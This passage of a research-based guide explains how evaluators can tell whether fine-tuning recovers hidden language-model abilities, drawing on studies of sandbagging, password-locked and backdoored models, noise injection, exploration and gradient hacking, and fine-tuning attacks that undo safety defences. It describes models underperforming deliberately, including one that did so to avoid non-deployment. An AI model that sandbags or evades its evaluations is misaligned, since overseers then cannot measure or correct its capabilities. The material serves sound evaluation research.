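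The recommendation is also easier to follow for some tests than others. For 20 short tasks, 16 demonstrations each would total 320, which a few experts could write. If a task takes an expert several days, even one demonstration is expensive. Taylor and colleagues used benchmarks with clear correct answers, and they warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

### Training on something else

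Training on easy, unrelated material might also remove sandbagging on the difficult task, and it would take less work. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to fail olympiad mathematics problems but do its best on everything else. They then trained it on answers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model they trusted, mostly to programming problems.

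When the instruction to sandbag stayed in the system prompt during training, training on programming answers or on chat answers written in the style of a pirate recovered much of the hidden mathematical performance. When the instruction appeared only in the final test, neither kind of training worked, because the model had behaved normally during training and there was no sandbagging to correct.

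The researchers then trained the model on good programming answers while the user's prompt asked it to fail. This recovered performance on olympiad problems even when the system prompt had not included the instruction to sandbag during training. But as a control, they trained it on normal code while the user asked for pirate-style comments, and this also recovered performance. Both methods had made the model generally worse at following its system prompt, including harmless instructions such as saying "cat" three times, so it also stopped following the instruction to sandbag.

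The improvement is therefore weak evidence about a model that underperforms without an instruction, as *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* concludes. The study also shows why an evaluator needs a control such as the pirate comments. Without one, training the model to reject requests to sandbag would have looked like a success.

### When the model reasons before it answers

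In the same experiments, the researchers ran into a difficulty with models that write a chain of thought. GPT-4.1 nano could supply answers, but the training also had to account for the reasoning that comes before them. The researchers tried letting gpt-oss-20b write its own reasoning and then training it on GPT-4.1 nano's answers, but the reasoning and the answers often disagreed. In one case, gpt-oss-20b planned to work out a list of prime factors in advance, but GPT-4.1 nano's answer solved the problem without doing so.

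Training on such mismatched pairs reduced the model's performance on mathematics even when nobody had told it to sandbag. The drop nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the mismatched pairs, and it grew when they had the model reason at greater length. An evaluator who saw the score stay low after this training could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability, when the training itself had lowered the score.

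Leaving the reasoning blank during training avoided this problem and worked better. But the model reasons again during the test, so a sandbagging model could learn to answer well without reasoning and still underperform when it reasons. It is not yet known whether the training would carry over to the test if a model were trying to exploit this difference between the two.

The researchers also used RL to reward reasoning that made the demonstrated answer more likely. This recovered nearly full performance when the demonstrations came from the same model without its instruction to sandbag. It failed when the demonstrations were GPT-4.1 nano's answers, even on olympiad problems. An evaluator with an honest version of the model would hardly need this method, since they could measure the ability by testing that version.

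### Whether the test models make the methods look too good

A method's success on a purpose-built model proves little if almost any training makes the hidden behaviour disappear. Basani, Tan and Li (2026) found such fragile behaviours in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey coded instructions hidden in a user's prompt and to deny doing so. The model obeyed about 82% of the time, but only 8% after training on 500 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples unrelated to deception.

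Training on 4,000 ordinary examples also largely undid the behaviour of a simpler model, which had been trained never to say the word "smile". It then said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. These models had hidden behaviours rather than hidden abilities, so the numbers don't apply directly to sandbagging. But they suggest that an evaluator should run ordinary, unrelated training as a comparison before crediting a more elaborate method with success.

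The same experiments give a reason to distrust confessions. After training intended to make the model admit its mistakes, the rate at which it confessed to following hidden instructions rose from under 1% to about 59%, even though it had almost stopped following them. It also confessed in about 28% of cases where the prompt contained no hidden instruction. An evaluator who trained a model this way and then asked whether it had been sandbagging could easily get a false confession.

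Some implanted behaviours are less fragile. In a comment on the work, Basani reports that a different model, trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, expressed this belief 77% of the time before ordinary training and 29% of the time after it. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a small Llama model whose hidden behaviour survived both training to respond like a pirate and training to be helpful, honest and harmless.

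The same post reports that pirate-style training could suppress a hidden behaviour without removing it. In some larger models, the behaviour came back when the researchers tried to make them stop talking like pirates. Temporary suppression may be enough for measuring capability, provided the evaluator tests the model while the suppression lasts. But further training to correct the model's style before the test could bring the underperformance back.

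### Choosing the training

The choice of method depends mainly on what the evaluator can supply. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation.

| What the evaluator has | Where to start | What to try if the score stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully written answers to the tested task | SFT on one demonstration, then 4, then 16, with many passes | Good answers sampled from the model itself, then RL |
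| Only the correct letters for multiple-choice questions | SFT on several hundred questions | Written explanations for some of the answers |
| Weak answers and a way to score attempts | SFT on the weak answers, followed by RL | Better demonstrations, or more attempts per round |
| Only a way to score attempts | A trial batch of several hundred attempts, then RL | Easier problems, to get some successes to build on |
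| Neither | SFT on the most similar task available | Finding someone who can write or judge a few answers |

It makes sense to start with SFT whenever correct demonstrations exist, because a run on a handful of examples is quick and SFT was more reliable than RL in the experiments. If the score keeps rising as demonstrations are added, the evaluator should keep adding them. If it levels off, the evaluator should check the quality of the demonstrations before treating the plateau as the model's limit. RL is a useful check here because it depends on how well someone can judge answers rather than write them.

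The test for the invented model that scored 29% has only 200 multiple-choice questions, and training on answer letters could take several hundred. If the evaluator trained on 100 of them and tested on the other 100, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. It would be better to keep all 200 for testing and write separate questions for training. Training on written explanations might require fewer questions, since long demonstrations worked well on other tasks, but this is a guess because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on bare answers to MMLU.

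Training settings can also determine the result. Too low a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) may leave the underperformance in place, and too high a rate may damage the model. The evaluator should try several rates and test general ability after each run. If an answer key or a stronger model supplied the demonstrations, someone should check a sample by hand, because frequent errors can limit the score however much further the model is trained.

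Training conditions should match test conditions as closely as possible, including the question format, the tools available and whether the model reasons before answering. A model that sandbags selectively could use any difference to perform well in training and badly in the test. If a mismatch is unavoidable, for example because the real task is too dangerous to demonstrate, the evaluator can at least train the model on several closely related tasks and check whether training on any of them changes the test score.

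## Telling recovered ability from newly taught ability

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by bringing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it something new, and often it does some of both. The invented model that rose from 29% to 52% may have been able to answer the extra 46 questions before fine-tuning, or it may have learned much of the improvement from the demonstrations.

Whether an ability was recovered or newly taught matters little for estimating what someone with the weights could achieve, except that it affects the cost. Recovering an ability can take only a handful of examples, while teaching one takes material that covers it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that good training data may become the main obstacle for attackers, and they cite a figure of over $200,000 for making WMDP's datasets and questions. If an evaluator trains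 on expert demonstrations that an attacker couldn't get, the new score may overestimate what that attacker could achieve.

The difference matters when an evaluator has to decide whether a model or its developer concealed an ability. An evaluator who mistakes teaching for recovery may accuse an honest developer, while one who mistakes recovery for teaching may keep trusting the model's other low scores. Even recovery doesn't prove concealment, since some honest models in the auditing game also improved after fine-tuning. The evaluator has to show that the model had the ability before fine-tuning and that something was suppressing it.

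### Keeping the answers out of the training

The simplest control is to train on some facts and test on other, independent ones, as Deeb and Roger did. This works less well for skills, because showing a model how to fix ten programs can teach it something about fixing an eleventh.

Even with facts, training can make a model better at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that knew no biology could go from 25% to 46% just by learning to do this, nearly as large a rise as in the invented case. The researchers also gave three other models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right answer on 405 questions, or 32% of the test.

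To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions, leaving 868 harder ones. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options. Instead, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. An evaluator who sees scores rise on the ordinary questions but not on these versions should suspect that the model has learned to spot right answers by their style.

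One of their failed experiments shows how misleading the ordinary format can be. To try to make hazardous facts harder to learn, they had another model rewrite biology documents to be false, then added these to the last stage of pre-training. The models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

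### Giving a comparison model the same training

A comparison model helps to estimate how much the training does for a model with nothing to hide. Here is an invented example. An evaluator fine-tunes a suspect model, and its score rises from 29% to 59%. The evaluator then gives the same demonstrations to a model of similar size whose training is known and which nobody trained to underperform. That model rises from 35% to 47%. The excess gain is

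$$(59 - 29) - (47 - 35) = 30 - 12 = 18 \text{ points}.$$

The comparison model gained 12 points by learning from the demonstrations and practicing the format. If the demonstrations helped the suspect model about as much, a hidden ability would explain the other 18 points of its gain.

The excess could have other explanations. The suspect model may simply learn faster, perhaps because its pre-training data included more biology. It may also have followed the test's format less well to begin with, for instance by writing explanations when the test required a letter. Chance also affects the result. With 200 questions, and treating the four scores as independent, the margin of error on the excess is about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be from 5 to 31 points. Comparing each model's answers question by question would usually narrow this range.

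The 18 points also don't measure how much ability was hidden. If the suspect model already knew everything in the demonstrations, all 30 points may be recovered ability. Even if the evaluator could establish the exact amount, that wouldn't show who hid the ability or whether anyone meant to.

Using several comparison models makes the result easier to interpret. A gain of 30 points stands out if ten honest models gain between 5 and 15, but not if they gain between 5 and 35.

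The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with different demonstrations. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses "train-before-test", which means giving models the same training before comparing them so that familiarity with the task doesn't decide the ranking. According to the paper, different training datasets can bring the same base model to substantially different scores on reasoning tasks. Even a benchmark's own training set may match its test poorly. For example, MMLU's training questions mostly concern reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. If an excess of 18 points disappears with a second set of demonstrations, it probably came from the choice of data.

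### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues made an unusually clean comparison possible by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they first filtered out text related to biological threats, and the stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models therefore had no hazardous knowledge to recover, apart from whatever the filters missed.

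The filtered models scored lower on WMDP, but the filter might also have removed many multiple-choice questions from their training data. To check whether this mattered, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened for hazardous biology. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model went from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about two points, so the gap of about ten points remained. Lack of practice with the format is therefore a poor explanation for the filtered model's low score, and the researchers conclude that the model most likely lacked the knowledge.

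Researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text on those subjects. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models that relied on post-training safeguards. But slow learning alone is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, as Rosati and colleagues showed by rescaling a model's weights.

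Training on unrelated text gives better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This quickly restored the scores of models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject. It did not raise the scores of the filtered models. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so those models must have kept the knowledge.

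An evaluator can run the same test on a suspect model. If the model's score rises after unrelated training, that is good evidence of recovery, as long as the model hasn't just learned the answer format. If the score doesn't rise, that is weaker evidence that no ability was hidden, because selective sandbagging can survive training on other tasks.

The filtered models did well on questions about research papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract, so they could use hazardous information they had never learned. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and gives it a search tool at the same time can't tell whether a higher score comes from the fine-tuning or from what the model found online. Testing each change separately would show which one raised the score.

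These were small models, and even the unfiltered one scored only a little over 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions.

### Setting the gain against the amount of training

Earlier attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge used very different amounts of training. In a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, the largest runs each study reported ranged from 2 to more than 54,000 examples and from 8 to 3,000 steps, though some were longer than necessary. A large gain is better evidence of recovery when it takes few examples, so it makes sense to test the model several times during training, not only at the end. If most of the gain comes within the first few examples and the score then levels off, the model probably had the ability already. If the score climbs steadily as the training covers more of the subject, it is more likely that the training taught the ability. But a model can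 also learn an answer format from a few examples, so an early jump is convincing only if the evaluator has accounted for that.

A simple calculation can sometimes rule out teaching. The answer letters for 16 four-option questions contain at most 32 bits of information, and the answers to 200 such questions contain 400. If a model trained on 16 questions with only their answer letters improves from 29% to 70% on 200 other questions, the letters can't have supplied the answers. The calculation is less useful for written demonstrations, which contain far more information.

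### Adding noise to the weights

Any fine-tuning on the task gives the model some information about it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added random numbers to a model's weights, which gives it no information about the task, and tested it again.

They argue that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already performing at its full ability, since a random change is far more likely to damage a skill than to create one. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the ability. A rise in the score would then suggest that the ability had been suppressed, and the evaluator could run this test without any demonstrations.

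For each test, Tice and colleagues tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws at each, making about 500 altered versions of the model. They then calculated an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score of any altered version. The models that were trying to do well had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. The sandbagging models, which had either received instructions to underperform, a password lock or an incentive to do badly, had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. For example, a password-locked Mistral 7B had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP without the password and 1.01 with it.

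The incentive case is the closest to real sandbagging. In a developer's note, the researchers told Mistral Large, a model of about 120 billion parameters, that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. They also instructed it to do its best, but it solved only 20 of 30 school mathematics problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. This is a single, fragile case. The original model stopped underperforming when the researchers removed a phrase about monitoring from its instructions.

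The ratio can also exaggerate what the noise recovered. Some of the models had instructions to get most answers wrong. If such a model scores 7% on four-option questions and noise makes it guess at random, its score rises to 25%, a ratio of 3.6, even though random guessing shows no recovered ability. An evaluator should therefore count only the part of a rise above chance.

Later work makes it hard to accept Tice and colleagues' claim that the pattern is distinctive enough to use without an honest model for comparison.

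### Random changes that improve honest models

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes to the weights can improve a model even when nobody has reason to suspect it has hidden abilities. Their method, RandOpt, creates 5,000 randomly altered versions of a model, tests each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50, and has those 50 vote on the answers to new questions.

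One of the models was the base version of OLMo3-7B, from before post-training. Its developers have published its training data and methods, so Gan and Isola could check that nobody had trained it to underperform. The table shows its accuracy on their seven tasks. Voting alone can raise a score, so the middle column shows accuracy with voting and the weights unchanged.

| Task | Unchanged model | Voting only | RandOpt |
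|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 9.8% | 11.5% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 31.3% | 36.2% | 59.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 13.9% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 29.1% | 39.1% | 40.5% |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 24.1% | 42.2% | 64.5% |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 29.0% | 35.4% | 44.3% |

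Voting accounts for nearly all the gain in programming but only a small part of the gain in mathematics. The score on Countdown roughly tripled. Several of the ratios would have fallen within the range that Tice and colleagues found for sandbagging models, although RandOpt uses ten times as many altered versions and also combines the best ones.

Gan and Isola attribute this to the many slightly different sets of weights near those of a large pre-trained model. Each is better at some tasks and worse at others, and the original is a compromise between them. A base model also predicts how text continues instead of giving the best answer it can, so it may show less than its full ability even if no one has hidden any of it.

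Part of the improvement was only in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the gains of another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had the right answer but in a format that the checking program rejected. On another 12.3%, the original model was wrong and RandOpt was right. An evaluator who adds noise should therefore check, by hand or with a more lenient program, whether the original model's answers were really wrong.

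### Whether choosing the best version supplies the information

The noise contains no information about the task, but choosing the best-scoring versions introduces some. If honest models improved only because of this choice, the argument from noise could in principle still hold.

However, the choice carries very little information. Tice and colleagues pick one version out of 500, which conveys at most nine bits. That is about enough to specify the answers to four or five four-option questions, but too little to have taught Mistral Large ten mathematics problems. Gan and Isola pick 50 versions out of 5,000, which conveys at most about 400 bits, but they test on different questions from those they use to choose, so these bits can't simply be the answers.

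The improvement also doesn't depend entirely on selecting the best altered versions. Gan and Isola made 500 randomly altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models and tested them all. On GSM8K, no altered version of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) matched the original. For the largest model (32 billion), 64% did at least as well as the original. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. Some of these versions only equalled the original, but the results still weaken the assumption that noise will harm a large honest model.

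Gan and Isola also cite work by Morris and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 208 bits, which is too little to contain much mathematics, so nearly everything the model needed must have been in its weights already. An evaluator could likewise allow fine-tuning to change only a few parameters, so that any large gain would be mostly recovered ability.

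So a rise in score after adding random noise, or after a tiny amount of training, is good evidence that the model largely had the ability already. It is much weaker evidence that anything was suppressing the ability, because honest models also have abilities they don't fully show. To make a case for suppression, the evaluator needs to add the same noise to comparison models and find that the suspect model improves far more. The evaluator should also choose the best version on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Gan and Isola do. Tice and colleagues choose and report on the same questions, so luck can inflate the ratio.

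Adding noise may also fail to reveal an ability the model has. Tice and colleagues point out that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile skills, which the noise could destroy before it disrupts the sandbagging.

### Checks on the model's internals and its wrong answers

Some newer methods leave the weights unchanged, so they can serve as a check on fine-tuning. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compare a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags. At a single layer, they find the one direction that best separates the two conditions. Then, while the model sandbags, they set its activations along that direction to their honest value. This recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models that sandbagged because of prompting, fine-tuning or RL. Such a small edit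 can hardly teach a model science, so if it raises the score as much as fine-tuning does, the gain from fine-tuning was probably recovery too.

The edit failed at every layer of the models that Tan and colleagues had treated with circuit breaking. Another method worked on those models, but it replayed stored activations from a prompt containing the password.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switch off some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They choose the heads whose links with related heads weaken most when the model sandbags. In four models, this recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Like a comparison model,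 the random heads are a control, used here to test whether switching off any heads would have helped as much.

Both methods require examples of the same model both answering honestly and sandbagging. Researchers who built the sandbagging into the model have such examples, but an evaluator testing a model they suspect of sandbagging usually doesn't.

One statistical check uses only the model's answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions should score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that it can identify the right answers but picks others. On 200 four-option questions, guessing would get about 50 right, and would get 35 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The model in the invented example got 58, so this check would not detect any hidden ability.

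That is only weak evidence of honesty. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose options E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, two scored far below chance, as low as 2.4%. Those two could avoid right answers, but they hadn't done so when told to underperform.

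Cacioli suggests looking for a change in which answer letters the model chooses. This would have caught Llama-3-8B, but it requires a record of the model's normal choices. Phi-3.5-mini picked J 18.8% of the time even when answering honestly, so a preference for certain letters doesn't by itself show that a model is sandbagging.

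## When a low score after fine-tuning shows inability

The checks that distinguish recovered ability from newly taught ability apply when fine-tuning raises a score, but sometimes the score barely rises. Suppose another model scores 29% on the 200 virus questions before fine-tuning and 33% afterwards. The model may lack knowledge of the subject, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring that knowledge out.

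In his post for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer sets out what a developer would have to show to rule out a failure of the training. His argument is about what the model might do by itself, and it covers fine-tuning on the dangerous task. It has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
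3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three are true, the model is performing close to its best by the time it is tested, so a low score shows inability. Clymer mostly discusses sandbagging, but he expects similar arguments to work for other causes of underperformance, such as an aversion to harmful tasks.

### Whether the model also underperforms in training

In Clymer's example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, collusion. It might be sandbagging on collusion alone, because that ability is especially important strategically. If so, it did its best on all five training tasks, and the training had no sandbagging to correct.

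With so few tasks, a random split protects poorly against sandbagging. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the task is missing from training. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both are missing is 22%, and for three it is 8%. The split works fairly well against widespread sandbagging, but a model that sandbags strategically would have reason to do so on only a few tasks.

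Training on examples of every tested task would solve this, but evaluators sometimes keep the training and test tasks separate so that the training doesn't teach the skill. Clymer gives the example of evading safety tests by misbehaving only when "2024" appears in the prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this from direct training, so success afterwards would be little evidence that a model had the skill before. Training on less similar tasks reduces this problem but makes it easier for a model to sandbag only on the test.

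Training and testing can differ even when the tasks are the same. During SFT, the model learns to predict the next word of an answer that someone else wrote, whereas during the test it continues its own answer. Clymer quotes Fabien Roger, who points out that a model able to recognise its own text could imitate the demonstrations during training and still underperform in the test. Models may well be able to recognise their own text. Clymer also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who suspects that companies train models to notice when a user has written text and presented it as the model's, since that is a common jailbreak.

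One remedy is to build demonstrations by inserting human-written passages into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word. The evaluator can also compare the probability the model assigns to correct answers with how often it writes them. If training raises the probability but not the frequency, the model may be holding back. RL avoids the problem because the model trains on text it wrote itself.

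### Whether the training penalises underperformance

Training on demonstrations penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the answers the model could give in use. If they are worse, training can lower the model's performance towards the demonstrators' level. Human grading has a similar weakness, because if graders can't tell a deliberately mediocre answer from the model's best one, they give both the same reward.

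This is already a concern in biology, where gpt-oss outscored human experts on one of OpenAI's tests. People can compensate by taking more time. Clymer notes that someone could spend a week writing or judging an answer that a model produces in five minutes, so he thinks human demonstrations and grades might fail broadly only when models are far more capable than people.

But a model can be better than people at particular things long before then. Clymer imagines one that recognises the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style and uses this to convince a monitoring system that it isn't in a test. A human tester in a hurry would probably never think to demonstrate this.

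Models may also do best with methods that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent trained to copy the humans might check less often and do worse.

For tasks with a clear outcome, such as writing a working program, the evaluator can avoid these problems by using RL with automatic scoring. That doesn't help with tasks such as giving good advice on a laboratory procedure, where someone still has to judge the answer.

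### Whether training removes what it penalises

Clymer expects SFT to remove sandbagging quickly if the demonstrations are good enough. A sandbagging model follows reasoning such as "I'm being evaluated, and I need to perform poorly to appear safe." Training can reduce the model's error by removing that reasoning, which should take few examples because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. The auditing game supports this, since one correct demonstration was enough there.

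There are several ways it could fail:

- **The sandbagging is rare.** If a model sandbags on one training task in 200, correcting it raises the average score by at most half a percentage point. Training may never correct such a small error, although that one task could be the dangerous one.
- **The ability did not come from direct training.** A model that learned new skills over several days might turn out to be able to keep learning for a month. If developers can't train it on month-long tasks, they can't train away its underperformance on them either.
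- **The model interferes with its own training.** In theory, a model could arrange to fail badly whenever training began to change its goals, so that training would steer away from the change. This is called gradient hacking. Clymer treats it as speculative and worries more about ordinary failures.

During RL, a model can also avoid trying the approaches that would succeed, which Clymer calls exploration hacking. In many versions of RL, the model tries the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

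Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that some models built to underperform resisted RL, and that supervised training on correct examples then restored their performance. So an evaluator should not treat a failed RL run as proof of inability when someone could still supply correct examples.

If nobody can, Clymer suggests having people tell the model which approach to try and then check that it really tries it. A developer could automate much of this by using one model to propose approaches and another to check how competently the tested model carries them out. If its performance looks suspiciously poor, a person would write better actions for it to learn from.

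Clymer considers experiments like those with password-locked models the strongest evidence that training removes sandbagging, but researchers can run them only if they have some other way to bring out the hidden ability.

### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

Clymer doesn't think every evaluation needs fine-tuning on the dangerous task. Prompting a helpful-only model is easier because the developer can use the same model for many tests. He expects helpful-only training to remove underperformance that appears across many tasks, so the developer mainly has to argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag on a few carefully chosen tasks.

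When he wrote the post, Clymer did not think models were capable of such targeted sandbagging. A developer could support this claim by showing that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones.

He also thinks that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, those scores may look odd, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it, since engineers work hard to make models good at useful things. But a low score won't look odd when nobody knows what score to expect. For example, Clymer himself has no idea how well a model should be able to manipulate its own activations to fool a probe.

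More recent evidence suggests that the strongest models can sandbag selectively. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that measured models' normal MMLU scores and then told them to aim for specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions sandbagged more readily. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models underperformed on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. By contrast, the small model Llama-3-8B sandbagged crudely by favouring two answer letters.

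Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. When these models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back during RL. They did so more often when they discovered the information in their environment than when it was in the system prompt. The researchers conclude that such models can already reason about a plan to hold back, and are limited mainly by how inclined they are to act on it.

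Most of this evidence shows what models can do, often when instructed to do it. There is less evidence about how often they would sandbag unprompted. *Option-Order Randomisation* does cite a 2024 finding that some frontier models schemed spontaneously, including by underperforming. In the mathematics experiment described at the start, the researchers gave the model a reason to fail but did not tell it to.

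A developer who only prompts a helpful-only version of a frontier model is therefore assuming that the model is not inclined to sandbag. This assumption is a weaker basis for a safety case than inability, because a model inclined to sandbag might hide that inclination. Clymer's original premise may still be reasonable for small models.

### A training run can stop too soon

Even the right kind of training can give a misleadingly low score if it is too short. Someone who can train for longer can keep the best version from any point in training, so a short test doesn't give an upper bound on the score they could reach.

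Short tests are particularly risky when the developer has added a defence against harmful fine-tuning, because the defence may slow the removal of refusals without preventing it. If the evaluator stops while the model is still refusing, the low score reflects the defence rather than a lack of ability.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading defences within dozens of steps. Defences that last through several rounds tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* cites an earlier version of the same review, which found that developers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences lasted several hundred in tests by other researchers.

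*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) directly tested whether defences survive longer training. It surveyed 15 defences and found that each was built to resist a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others are meant to make harmful training damage the model's general ability.

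The researchers applied six of the defences, one at a time, to each of four open-weight models. They then trained both the defended and undefended versions to comply with harmful requests, in three training settings, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. Each run made three passes through the same data. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's general ability and its harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1 by how useful its answers were to someone making harmful requests.

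All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average, but that count includes increases as small as 0.022. The results for Llama-3.1 are more informative, because the defences made almost no difference by the end of the most aggressive setting. The six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

The table shows four other results from the most aggressive setting.

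| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, with scores below 0.069 in all three settings. However, the defended model started with much less general ability than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664. Evaluators should test several versions saved during training, because the last version of Qwen3 with VAA was neither the most harmful nor the most capable.

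Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, with one dataset, for only three passes. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended models, so many of these defences would mislead only an evaluator who stopped very early. The study also measured whether models gave useful answers to harmful requests, not the limits of their knowledge. It can therefore help show whether anti-refusal training has run long enough, but not whether a model that no longer refuses knows any virology.

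*TamperBench*, from February 2026, varied the strength of the training as well as its type. For each of 21 models, the researchers searched for the settings that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 on the same harmfulness scale. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as smaller models from the same families.

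Without the limit on lost ability, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful on the scale had fallen from 59% to 18% on the general test. If an evaluator damaged a model this badly and then tested it on viruses, a low score would be weak evidence of what the original model knew.

The researchers also tuned some defences against a deliberately weakened attack. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or above with every tuned defence. An evaluator who tried only the weak attack would have thought the defended model was safe.

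*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) reports one of the stronger recent results for a defence. Its method, Patcher, simulates a long attack and records the resulting change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model to stay safe with both its normal weights, $\theta$, and the altered weights, $\theta + \delta$. Reusing $\delta$ for many training updates saves compute, which makes it practical to simulate longer attacks.

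On one benchmark, a model protected by Patcher gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests after an attack, compared with 56.0% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. This attack was several times longer than the simulated attacks Patcher trained against, so the protection extended beyond their length. But when the attack used data from a less familiar source, the rates were 71.4% with Patcher and 76.1% without it. The protection also weakened as the attack used more examples.

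These are the developers' own results, and most come from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. After the attack with familiar data, all three rival defences did worse than ordinary safety training, so the tests may have understated how well those defences can work. Even so, methods like this could make short evaluations less reliable.

Zloczower and colleagues cite a check from Carlini and colleagues, which is to plot an attack's success against the effort spent and confirm that doubling the effort doesn't increase success. An evaluator can do the same with fine-tuning. If doubling the training raises the score, the first score was not the model's limit. If it doesn't, the evaluator still needs to check the demonstrations, because poor ones can also make a score level off. When the assumed attacker could do much more training than the evaluator has done, it is safer to continue up to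 the amount that attacker could do.

### What to report before calling a score an upper bound

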